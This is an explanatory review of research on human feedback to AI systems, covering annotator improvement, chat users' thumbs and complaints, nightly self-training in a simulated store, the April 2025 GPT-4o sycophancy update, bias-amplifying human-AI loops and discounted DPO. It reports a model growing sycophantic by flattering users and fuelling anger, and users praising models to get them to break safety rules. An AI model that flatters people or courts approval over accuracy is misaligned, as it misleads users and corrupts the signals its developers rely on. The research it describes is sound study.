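Annotators can also improve as they work. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) asked 30 volunteers to check conversations between a user and an AI assistant on tasks such as booking a hotel. Each conversation appeared beside a list of the steps the assistant was supposed to follow. In four out of five conversations, the researchers had given the assistant an extra instruction at some point, such as to skip or repeat steps.

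The volunteer first rated how closely the assistant had followed the list. She then read a description of the extra instruction and reported whether the assistant had carried it out. Some of these descriptions were false, and a volunteer who said "yes" or "partly" to one of them was confirming something that hadn't happened. The researchers divided each volunteer's work into thirds:

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
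|---|---|---|---|
| False descriptions confirmed | 33% | 22% | 17% |
| True descriptions confirmed | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| Start of the change placed within one turn | 77% | 84% | 76% |

False confirmations fell by half, and the volunteers confirmed slightly more true descriptions at the end than at the start. They seem to have become better at telling true descriptions from false ones, because if they had only become readier to say no, they would have confirmed fewer of both. Differences between hasty and careful volunteers can't explain the trend, since the thirds come from the same people, but such differences might explain the trend with the permission prompts.

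The evidence for this trend is weak, though. Burdisso and colleagues report no significance test, and their numbers work out to only about 50 or 60 false descriptions in each third, so a drop from 33% to 17% is at the edge of what chance could produce. People also confirmed 45% of false descriptions when the assistant had gone wrong in some other way but only 8% when it had behaved properly, so a few more conversations of the second kind in the last third would lower the rate. The volunteers did not get steadily better at finding where the change started.

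In about three in five conversations, a final screen showed volunteers the real instruction and the point where it began, next to their own answer. This let them discover if they had agreed to something false, which the testers who approved a dangerous command had no chance to do during the session. The study had no group that worked without this screen. The volunteers also worked for only about 25 minutes on average and could stop at any time, so they had little time to tire.

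### Comments on the annotators' own work

Annotators can also learn from the people who commission their work. For about a year, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups who annotated for IBM. They questioned an AI system that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looked up documents and based its answers on them. They corrected its answers and marked which passages were relevant. Seven of the annotators were IBM employees who could reach the researchers by instant message or video call. Another 40 worked for an outside firm and received the researchers' comments in batches through an intermediary.

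In the pilot, both groups wrote conversations that the system found too easy. The researchers asked for harder questions, improved the instructions and added hints to the software. Dividing the reported averages by the length of the conversations shows how much the work changed:

| | Pilot: outside firm | Pilot: IBM | Later: outside firm | Later: IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
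| Corrected answers per turn | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Different relevant passages per turn | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Both groups improved, and the group in direct contact improved more on most measures. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the IBM group's conversations and 69% of the outside firm's, even though the firm had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations.

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the gap to the closer contact, but the groups differed in other ways. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour and paid the outside ones for each accepted conversation, which rewards speed. The IBM group spent 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, and the outside group spent 30 to 45. Most of the IBM annotators had at least five years' experience, while most of the outside annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The IBM annotators also did the reviewing, so they were partly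 judging their own group's work. The researchers acknowledge the differences in pay and the possible bias in reviewing.

The survey also suggests that practice doesn't always correct a misunderstanding. Annotators were supposed to check the passages before correcting the answer. Of the ten outside annotators who had written more than 100 conversations, three still described the steps in the wrong order. All seven IBM annotators gave the right order.

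### Why some people fade and others improve

In the two studies where annotators improved, they learned something about how well they were doing. As far as Anthropic describes the session, the testers approving commands did not. This fits the idea that learning about one's mistakes protects against decline, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish it. Approving commands in real work also teaches people very little about their mistakes. A user who approves a harmless command without reading it can carry on working, and the damage from a harmful one may appear days later, when she may not connect it to her approval.

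The studies also differ in how often there were errors to catch. Each tester encountered one dangerous command in a whole session, while more than half of the scored emissions values were wrong and roughly a third of the descriptions in the conversation study were false. The usual reluctance to report something rare may therefore have affected the testers most. Some of that reluctance is reasonable. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and reading each takes ten seconds, a user spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command she sees. That is worth the time if the command would delete a company's database, but not if it would delete a scratch file. When errors are rare, people also have few mistakes to learn from, so they tend to lack both feedback and practice at catching errors.

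There is only weak evidence that higher stakes keep people attentive. The bonus in the emissions study had no consistent effect, but it gave the average participant only a one-in-ten chance of an extra £0.75 on top of £1.95, so it was a poor test of high stakes. Mou and colleagues cite two studies of radiologists, whose work can decide whether a patient gets treatment. In hospital records of more than 117,000 scans, trainees' draft reports matched their supervisors' final versions less closely as the working day went on, with some recovery around midday. This suggests that high stakes don't prevent decline, although a draft can differ from the final version without being medically wrong.

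In the other study, 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. They correctly cleared 83% of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. They therefore raised more false alarms later in the morning, the opposite of what the testers did with dangerous commands. A developer who assumes that tired people always let errors through could correct their judgements in the wrong direction.

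Other researchers have proposed that sustained distress, which judging upsetting material may cause, shifts different annotators' preferences in the same direction, but this framework has not yet been tested.

A modified version of the permission-prompt experiment could separate these influences. Before the session, the researchers would randomly choose when each tester sees the dangerous command, and they would record who leaves before reaching it. They would also count refusals of harmless commands. Some testers would see a dangerous command once in ten prompts and others once in a hundred, and half of each group would find out immediately when they had missed one. Some would work on a project they would be sorry to lose.

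A company could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in everyday use to monitor how carefully people read. But each imitation makes errors less rare, and if the software then reveals it, the user learns how she is doing. Measuring her attention might therefore improve it.

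## Chat users' reactions and the loop between users and system

A chatbot user can read an answer and close the window, whereas a programmer has to answer a permission prompt before work can continue. The developers of a deployed chat system therefore learn only from the reactions users happen to leave.

### What users leave behind

The clearest way for users to react is to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but only 1–3% do so, according to an estimate cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites evidence that frequent requests for such feedback can make people less satisfied.

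Users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people receive an answer and 900 like it. If 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs up and 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs down, the developer gets nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down, so approval appears to be 47% when it is really 90%. With a million users, the figure would still be 47%. If satisfied users then start pressing twice as often, apparent approval rises to 64% even though actual approval hasn't changed.

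People also react in their next message by rephrasing the question, complaining, supplying a correction or saying thanks. These messages come only from people who continue the conversation, so they leave out those who stopped because they got what they needed or gave up. They also leave out people who believed a wrong answer, because people can't complain about an error they haven't noticed.

Chang and colleagues tried to learn from users who give no explicit feedback. They recorded mouse movements and used webcams to track where people looked. The 59 paid workers in their dataset asked chatbots about topics of their choice and rated the answers. In 695 comparisons between two answers, programs given only the text predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time. A program that also used the mouse and gaze records was right 64% of the time. A prediction with that accuracy carries about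 0.06 bits of information. If 2% of users press a feedback button and every press carries a full bit, the average is lower, at 0.02 bits per user.

The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose which features of the records to keep using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task, and someone glancing at an answer on a phone leaves no mouse movements.

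### Complaints and praise in real conversations

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in what people typed in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people try out and compare language models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats, so it leaves out anyone who wanted privacy.

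The researchers labelled every user message after the first in each of 108 conversations. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback could be a rephrased request, a complaint with or without a correction, or a request for something the answer had left out. The table shows how many messages contained either kind of feedback.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
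| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare. But the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset that other researchers built from examples of feedback, which inflates the LMSYS column. The lower rows also include only people who were still talking. Fewer than half of the LMSYS conversations reached a third message, and many of the people who left may have been satisfied, so the rising share of feedback doesn't show that the answers got worse.

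Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the messages in thousands of conversations. They report that, on the conversations they had labelled themselves, 61% of the messages the model flagged as feedback were feedback, and that it found only 36% of all the feedback. The 61% figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where about 83% of messages contain feedback, because flagging messages at random would then be right about 83% of the time. The automatic labels were still much less reliable than the researchers' own, which had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70.

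Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many users praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints seem to be about poor answers.

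### Why training on complaints gave mixed results

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either from the original request alone or with the old answer and the complaint in view. It also rewrote randomly chosen answers for comparison. The researchers trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. These are the results for training on WildChat:

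| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten from the request | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Rewriting that used the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions, but the worst of the three kinds of rewriting on the long ones. Training on LMSYS showed the same pattern, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on the short questions. A simpler method, which encourages answers that users praised and discourages those they criticised, left Vicuna's score on the short questions almost unchanged and lowered it on the long ones.

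The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that lessons aimed at a model's failures may help only with easier tasks, but this mostly restates the result. The second is more convincing. Users state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following instructions.

The training method makes such guessing likely. The model is given only the original request, but the rewritten answer it learns from includes something the user asked for later. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model learns to answer ordinary requests for pasta with vegan recipes. In the LMSYS data, a reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the complaint higher than the one written without it in 19% of pairs. When the reward model was also given the complaint,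 the figure rose to 48%.

The comparison with random answers may also understate how much a system can learn from complaints. The automatic labels were poor, so many of the answers labelled "criticised" may not have drawn a complaint, and many of the random answers drew one if complaints are as common as the table of messages suggests.

### What a complaint tells the model

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that automated judges overlook the improvement. To know exactly what was wrong with each answer, they had a model introduce errors, one at a time, into answers to 500 hard questions, such as programming and mathematics problems. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database lost its condition and would have deleted every account.

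Two models then tried to improve the flawed answers, either without feedback or with one of three kinds of feedback. A stronger model checked whether the error was gone.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | Qwen3-8B (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| States the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Compared with no feedback, stating the fix therefore resolved about 9 to 32 percentage points more cases, naming the problem 6 to 17 points more, and saying only that a problem existed 3 to 10 points more. The paper's text gives a slightly higher figure, 35 points, for the small model's gain when the feedback states the fix. The large model gains less because it finds most of the errors by itself. Stating the fix removed a similar share of the remaining errors for both models, 68% for the large one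 and 62% for the small one.

Saying only that a problem exists is similar to giving a thumbs-down, but here the statement was always true. A real user may give a thumbs-down only because she didn't like what she read.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They first had a model discard complaints that reflected one person's wishes, like the request for vegan pasta. The model classified only 48% as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. When shown the complaint, the large model resolved 89% of the cases, compared with 70% without it, and the small model resolved 53%, compared with 26%.

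The real complaints are weaker evidence than the planted errors. The checking model assessed whether the new answer did what the user had requested, which favours the version that was given the request. Its chance-corrected agreement with a human annotator was also low, at 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. They asked the strong model which answer was better, without showing it the feedback. For the planted errors, it chose the corrected answer in 55% of the large model's cases and 81% of the small model's. For the real complaints, it did so in only 34% and 54%. Some of the other verdicts were ties. In a further test, the large model was worse at judging the small model's correction of an error when the large model had itself needed feedback to fix that error. A user can therefore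 notice a fault that both the model and its automated grader miss.

This may explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since GPT-4 graded their models and may have missed improvements on the harder questions. But the two studies also used feedback differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a model the complaint while it corrected the answer in question, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a model on past complaints and then gave it new questions from other people. A complaint that helps a model correct one answer can still be poor training data for answering other questions.

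### A model that learns from its users every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when such lessons accumulate. A small language model worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online store. It attempted 30 tasks a day for a simulated user, who reacted in words. Each night, the software trained a small set of added weights on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran most versions five times.

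When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts using the user's reaction, its score peaked at about 52 on day 6, lost nearly all of the gain by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp also tried a separate, fixed judge that read only the user's request and reaction. One version scored polite thanks as approval. In one case, a user wanted loafers and the assistant bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the assistant the top score. In three of the five runs, the assistant learned from between one and three such failures on the first night, and its scores dropped to 0–3 and never recovered.

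The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks but only 9–22 by day 60, no better than when the model judged itself. At least 90% of the lessons in those four runs were successes, but the model learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the outcome. Kongsilp does not settle what caused the decline, but suggests limiting the judge that knew the outcome to two lessons a day to test whether having so few lessons explains it.

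The simulated user's standards never changed, so user drift can't explain these declines. A company whose users' approval fell in the same way might wrongly conclude that people had become harder to please.

In the store, the model learned little besides completing the purchase. It bought something in 19% of the test tasks before training and in 99% after learning from true outcomes, but the products matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had mostly stopped buying. Two or three bad lessons might do less damage to a more complex skill.

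When chatbot users can't check an answer, their reactions can't reliably show whether it was right. Customers in a customer-service test were in the same position. They could not see the database in which the agent changed their bookings, and they often sincerely thanked it after it had failed. As a result, 80% of the attempts accepted by the judge reading their reactions were failures. The share of test tasks completed by a larger version of the model fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It also fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes, so learning from failures accepted as successes doesn't explain the whole decline.

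Across 97 two-week runs in the store, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a fairer test because every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 two-week runs that used the separate judge, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 0–3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and the remaining run had learned nothing.

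### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI learned from the reactions of real users on a much larger scale, with about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

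In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

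A small example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from the thumbs gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If training adds the two together, with a weight w on the thumbs, the frank answer leads by

0.3 − 0.5w

At w = 0.2, the frank answer still scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one. Once w exceeds 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes it more common, although the main signal still gives the frank one a higher score.

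OpenAI has not published the real weights or said what happened when it removed the thumbs signal alone. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. The company called its account an early assessment and said each change may have contributed. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such trials compare versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. The ratings were therefore used both to train the model and to measure its success, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and trials.

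Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself, which the company's release process didn't test for. OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. One case doesn't show that testers are usually right, because that also depends on how often they had worried about updates that turned out well.

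OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and favour users' long-term satisfaction over their immediate reactions. It did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

The update could have gone wrong even if users' feedback hadn't drifted. If people have always pressed thumbs up slightly more often for agreeable answers, their ratings have a constant bias, and training on them can make the model too agreeable. But OpenAI also said that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user who likes a flattering answer at first may be annoyed by the flattery after ten answers.

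It may also have the opposite effect. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic answers made people trust, prefer and depend on a system more. OpenAI has not published a record of the same users' reactions over weeks that would show which effect is stronger.

### People who learned a system's bias

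A user can prefer flattering answers without changing her mind about anything else. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether working with a biased system changes the judgements people make before they see its answer.

The researchers first showed 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces each. Each set appeared for half a second, and people said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

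A new group of people judged the faces for 150 trials alone, then for 300 with the program. In each trial with the program, they gave their own answer, saw the program's and could change theirs. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program, their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the program's response to that set, so they weren't just copying it.

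In other versions of the experiment, participants saw other people's answers, or the label misstated where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What people were told | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Program | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | Program | 49.0% | 54.6% |

Answers from other people had no significant effect when they were correctly labelled. So the program influenced people partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people believed the answers came from a program. When the program's answer differed from theirs, people switched to it 33% of the time, compared with 11% when they knew the other answer came from a person. Tiredness can't easily explain the growing bias, because the people who saw other people's answers did as many trials.

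### Why the program exaggerated the bias

The program turned a bias of three percentage points into one of 15 because it had learned from noisy answers. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training it on artificial labels. The program's bias was three points when the labels were accurate apart from a three-point bias, but it answered "more sad" every time when the labels were random apart from the same bias. With random labels, the faces didn't help it predict the label, so always giving the slightly more common answer matched the training data best.

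Random errors can therefore do harm even in large numbers, because they can hide the real differences between cases and leave a small shared bias as the strongest pattern.

RLHF can exaggerate a bias in a similar way, because training pushes a model towards the answers with the highest scores. Suppose annotators choose a flattering answer over an equally good frank one 53% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. If the language model at first gives each answer half the time, the share of flattering answers after ideal training is

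1 / (1 + exp(−0.12 / penalty))

The model produces flattering responses 77% of the time when the penalty for moving away from the starting point is 0.1, and 92% of the time when the penalty is 0.05.

### Dots and photographs

Glickman and Sharot found the same kind of learning in a second task, where people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. The 120 participants worked with three programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made random errors. After 30 trials with the biased program, people's average overestimate grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up with 50 people and more trials, the bias averaged about five points and kept growing. The accurate program made people's estimates more accurate.

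People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally large. Asking annotators whether a system has influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the images showed white men. They had 100 people choose the most likely financial manager from six faces, before and after seeing either these images or abstract patterns. People who had seen the generated images chose white men significantly more often than before, while those who had seen the patterns did not.

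These experiments show that a system can change how people judge things, but the tasks were unlike rating chatbot answers. People saw each set of faces for half a second and never learned whether they were right, so they had good reason to learn from a program that seemed competent. Someone rating a chatbot's advice about her own job can also rely on what she knows about the work.

### Going round the loop

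Put together, these findings suggest how a small bias could grow in a deployed chat system:

1. Users' reactions favour some kinds of answer slightly, for example agreeable ones.
2. The developer trains the system on those reactions, which makes such answers more common.
3. People see more of these answers and come to expect them.
4. Their reactions favour such answers more strongly than before.
5. The developer trains the next version on the new reactions.

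Whether the bias grows depends on how much the system exaggerates it and how far people follow. If people start with a bias b, the system multiplies it by k, and people then move a share s of the way towards the system, their new bias is

b × (1 + s(k − 1))

In the face experiment, k was about 5, and people moved an average of about 40% of the way toward the system's bias. A three-point bias in people would become 15 points in the system and then about 8 in people. If the same proportions held for a second round, the next system would have a bias of about 39 points and its users about 20. The bias would keep growing unless people lost more than 60% of it between rounds. They might, since people in the face experiment corrected a small initial bias within a few blocks when they worked alone. If k is below 1, which might happen if a developer corrects a known bias, the loop shrinks the bias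 instead.

Nobody ran that second round. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the program on the answers of the people it had influenced. The other studies each cover only part of the loop:

| Link | Evidence | In a deployed chat system? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions favour some answers for the wrong reasons | Liu and colleagues found praise for unsafe answers | Yes, in recorded chats |
| Training on reactions changes the system | Liu and colleagues, Kongsilp, OpenAI | Yes, in GPT-4o, but with other changes at the same time |
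| The system changes people's own judgements | Glickman and Sharot | No |
| People's changed reactions alter the next version | None | No |

Chat users may be caught in another loop that doesn't require retraining the model. Dohnány et al. propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable person's cognitive biases can reinforce each other over many conversations, because each reply responds to what the person just said. Their proposal is a framework, not an experiment. If they are right, a user's standards could shift even if the developer never trained on her feedback.

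Researchers can't easily tell from an ordinary chat service's records whether the whole loop is operating. If thumbs-up ratings become more common over a year, the answers may have improved, the system may have learned to flatter, users may have grown used to its style, or those who disliked it may have left. A company could separate these explanations by randomly assigning new users to one of two versions of a system, one more agreeable than the other, for several months. Both groups, including people who had stopped using the service, would then judge the same set of previously unseen answers. A difference between the groups would show that the system had changed its users' standards. To test whether users' judgements in turn change the system, the company would train one new model on each group's judgements and compare how agreeable the two models were.

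## Training on judgements that go out of date

Suppose a chatbot's users preferred long answers for most of last year and now prefer short ones. A developer who trains on the whole year's judgements, weighted equally, will get a model that writes long answers, because most of the judgements favour them and ordinary training treats the recent ones as noise.

### Giving older judgements less weight

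Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, uses the language model's own probabilities as scores. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely than it was at the start:

score = penalty × log(probability now / probability at the start)

The penalty is the strength of the pull towards the starting point, as in RLHF.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to preferences that change. They assume a drifting version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the scores depend on the time t of the judgement:

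P(A preferred at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A(t) − r_B(t))))

The developer wants the scores for the present, time T, but has only judgements from earlier steps. Non-stationary DPO fits a single set of scores to all of them and multiplies the loss for each judgement by a discount:

loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log(1 + exp(−h))

Here h is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and log(1 + exp(−h)) is the ordinary DPO loss. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a judgement from the latest step has full weight, one from 14 steps earlier has about half, and one from 50 steps earlier has 8%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The developer needs to know when people gave each judgement but not how their preferences changed.

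Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one, judged by current preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall is at most

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where d is the number of features that determine the scores, B is an upper limit on the total drift, and n is the number of comparisons. If B is fixed, halving this limit takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard results for preferences that never change. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows with the length of the record and collecting for longer no longer lowers the limit. The proof also assumes that the developer knows B and uses it to set γ. It covers only models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, which excludes language models trained in the usual way.

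### Tests with simulated drift

The researchers simulated all the drift in their experiments. In the simplest experiment, which had 20 comparisons per step, a program's preferences stayed the same for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed at their new values. Discounted training predicted over 80% of current preferences correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and clearly beat ordinary DPO. Using only the most recent 33 steps worked about as well but took more training.

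The other experiments used Llama 2, an older language model. In one, the preferences came from surveys of public opinion and moved gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The model predicted more than 60% of the new preferences after discounted training, and about 55% after ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt did not help much.

In another, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. The researchers selected comparisons so that the two models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of them. When nearly all the labels changed and the switch came late, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. The weights explain why. This table shows how much of the total weight falls on labels from the new reward model:

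| Step at which the labels changed (of 100) | Equal weights | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If every label reverses at step 81, equal weighting teaches the model the old preferences, because they have 80% of the weight. The discount gives the new preferences most of the weight.

Discounting made little difference when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the comparisons or fewer, and it did no harm when nothing had changed. But in an experiment where the preferred quality switched from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know.

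### When discounting pays

With one judgement per step, the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on never add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), however long the record is. At γ = 0.95, that limit is equivalent to 20 judgements at full weight. In the language-model tests with 10,000 comparisons, each step contained about 100, so the same discount kept the equivalent of about 2,000 comparisons. This helps explain why discounting did no harm in those tests when preferences stayed the same.

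A smaller record shows the cost. Suppose an annotator has rated 1,000 similar items on a 100-point scale, each with a random error of 20 points, while her standard moved steadily in one direction. The developer wants to estimate her current standard from a weighted average. Older ratings make the estimate out of date, but discounting them leaves more random error. At γ = 0.95, the random error is the same as in a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or 39, ratings. The table gives the typical total error in points:

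| Drift from first to last rating | Equal weights | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The strong discount beats equal weighting only if her standard has drifted by more than about six points. The mild discount is better than the strong one in every row, and it beats equal weighting once the drift exceeds about three points. A developer with no estimate of the drift can't tell which weighting to use.

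Older pairwise comparisons need discounting less often, because a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, as in Ji and Chen's short windows. Discounting them helps when the annotator would now choose differently.

Discounting old judgements also discards good data when only some of them are out of date. Users who have come to prefer short answers may still want the same things from a recipe, but the discount reduces the weight of all their old judgements. If questions about a rare illness came up only in the first month, the model learns almost nothing from the judgements about them. Discounting also gives the most weight to the worst judgements if the latest ones come from the end of a tiring session.

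### Deferring to a person whose reliability changes

When each question has a right answer, software can respond to a person's changing reliability by deciding when to consult her. Researchers call this learning to defer. If the software is 90% sure of its own label for a photograph, it should ask an annotator who is right 95% of the time, but keep the photograph if her accuracy has fallen to 85%. In general, it should defer at time t when

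P(she is right at time t) ≥ P(the software's best label is right)

Earlier methods leave out t, so they use something like the person's average reliability. Mou and colleagues include t. Their network has one output for each possible label and one for deferring to the person. Training raises the "defer" output on examples the person labelled correctly, and the software defers whenever that output is the highest. One version of the network has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session. Another has a memory that it updates based on whether the person's last known answer was right. The software has this information only for cases it gave the person, and only if someone later verifies the answer.

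For the photo-sorting test, the researchers simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators, compressed into 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the person and software together labelled correctly:

| Annotator | Ignoring time | Separate output per position | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| B | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
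| C | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The gain was largest for annotator A, whose accuracy dropped sharply after step 30. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers instead of simulating them, the version with memory gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be due to chance.

Most of the gain came from knowing in advance how each simulated expert's accuracy would change, which was possible because the experts followed the same pattern in training and testing. Withholding information about whether an expert's answers were right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. That information mattered more when the researchers added an unexpected lapse, but it still contributed only 0.58 points in the case they highlight. A developer who hires a new annotator doesn't know when she will tire, so the gains would probably be smaller.

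The method also improved results on chest X-rays and abusive tweets, but the experts in those tests were less realistic. The researchers took the radiologist's decline in accuracy from a study of fatigue and exaggerated it so that differences between the methods would show. They made up the accuracy curves for the tweets.

If the software stops consulting someone during a lapse, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally consulting her anyway. They also warn that employers could use the records of her accuracy to monitor her, and say that she should be able to overrule the software.

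The method doesn't transfer directly to preferences, because nobody can verify whether an annotator was right to prefer a warmer answer. A developer could still use it for the parts of a judgement that have known answers, such as whether a reply states a fact correctly.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Both methods assume that the person has changed. When ratings fall, a developer first has to find out whether the outputs have become worse or the judge has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for language models that grade other models' answers. The judge's provider may update it without notice, and the scores then change even though the product being graded has not.

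Li's solution is a fixed set of human-labelled items called anchors. After every few new answers, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again, and the software records the gap between that score and the human label. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the average gap moves, the judge must have changed.

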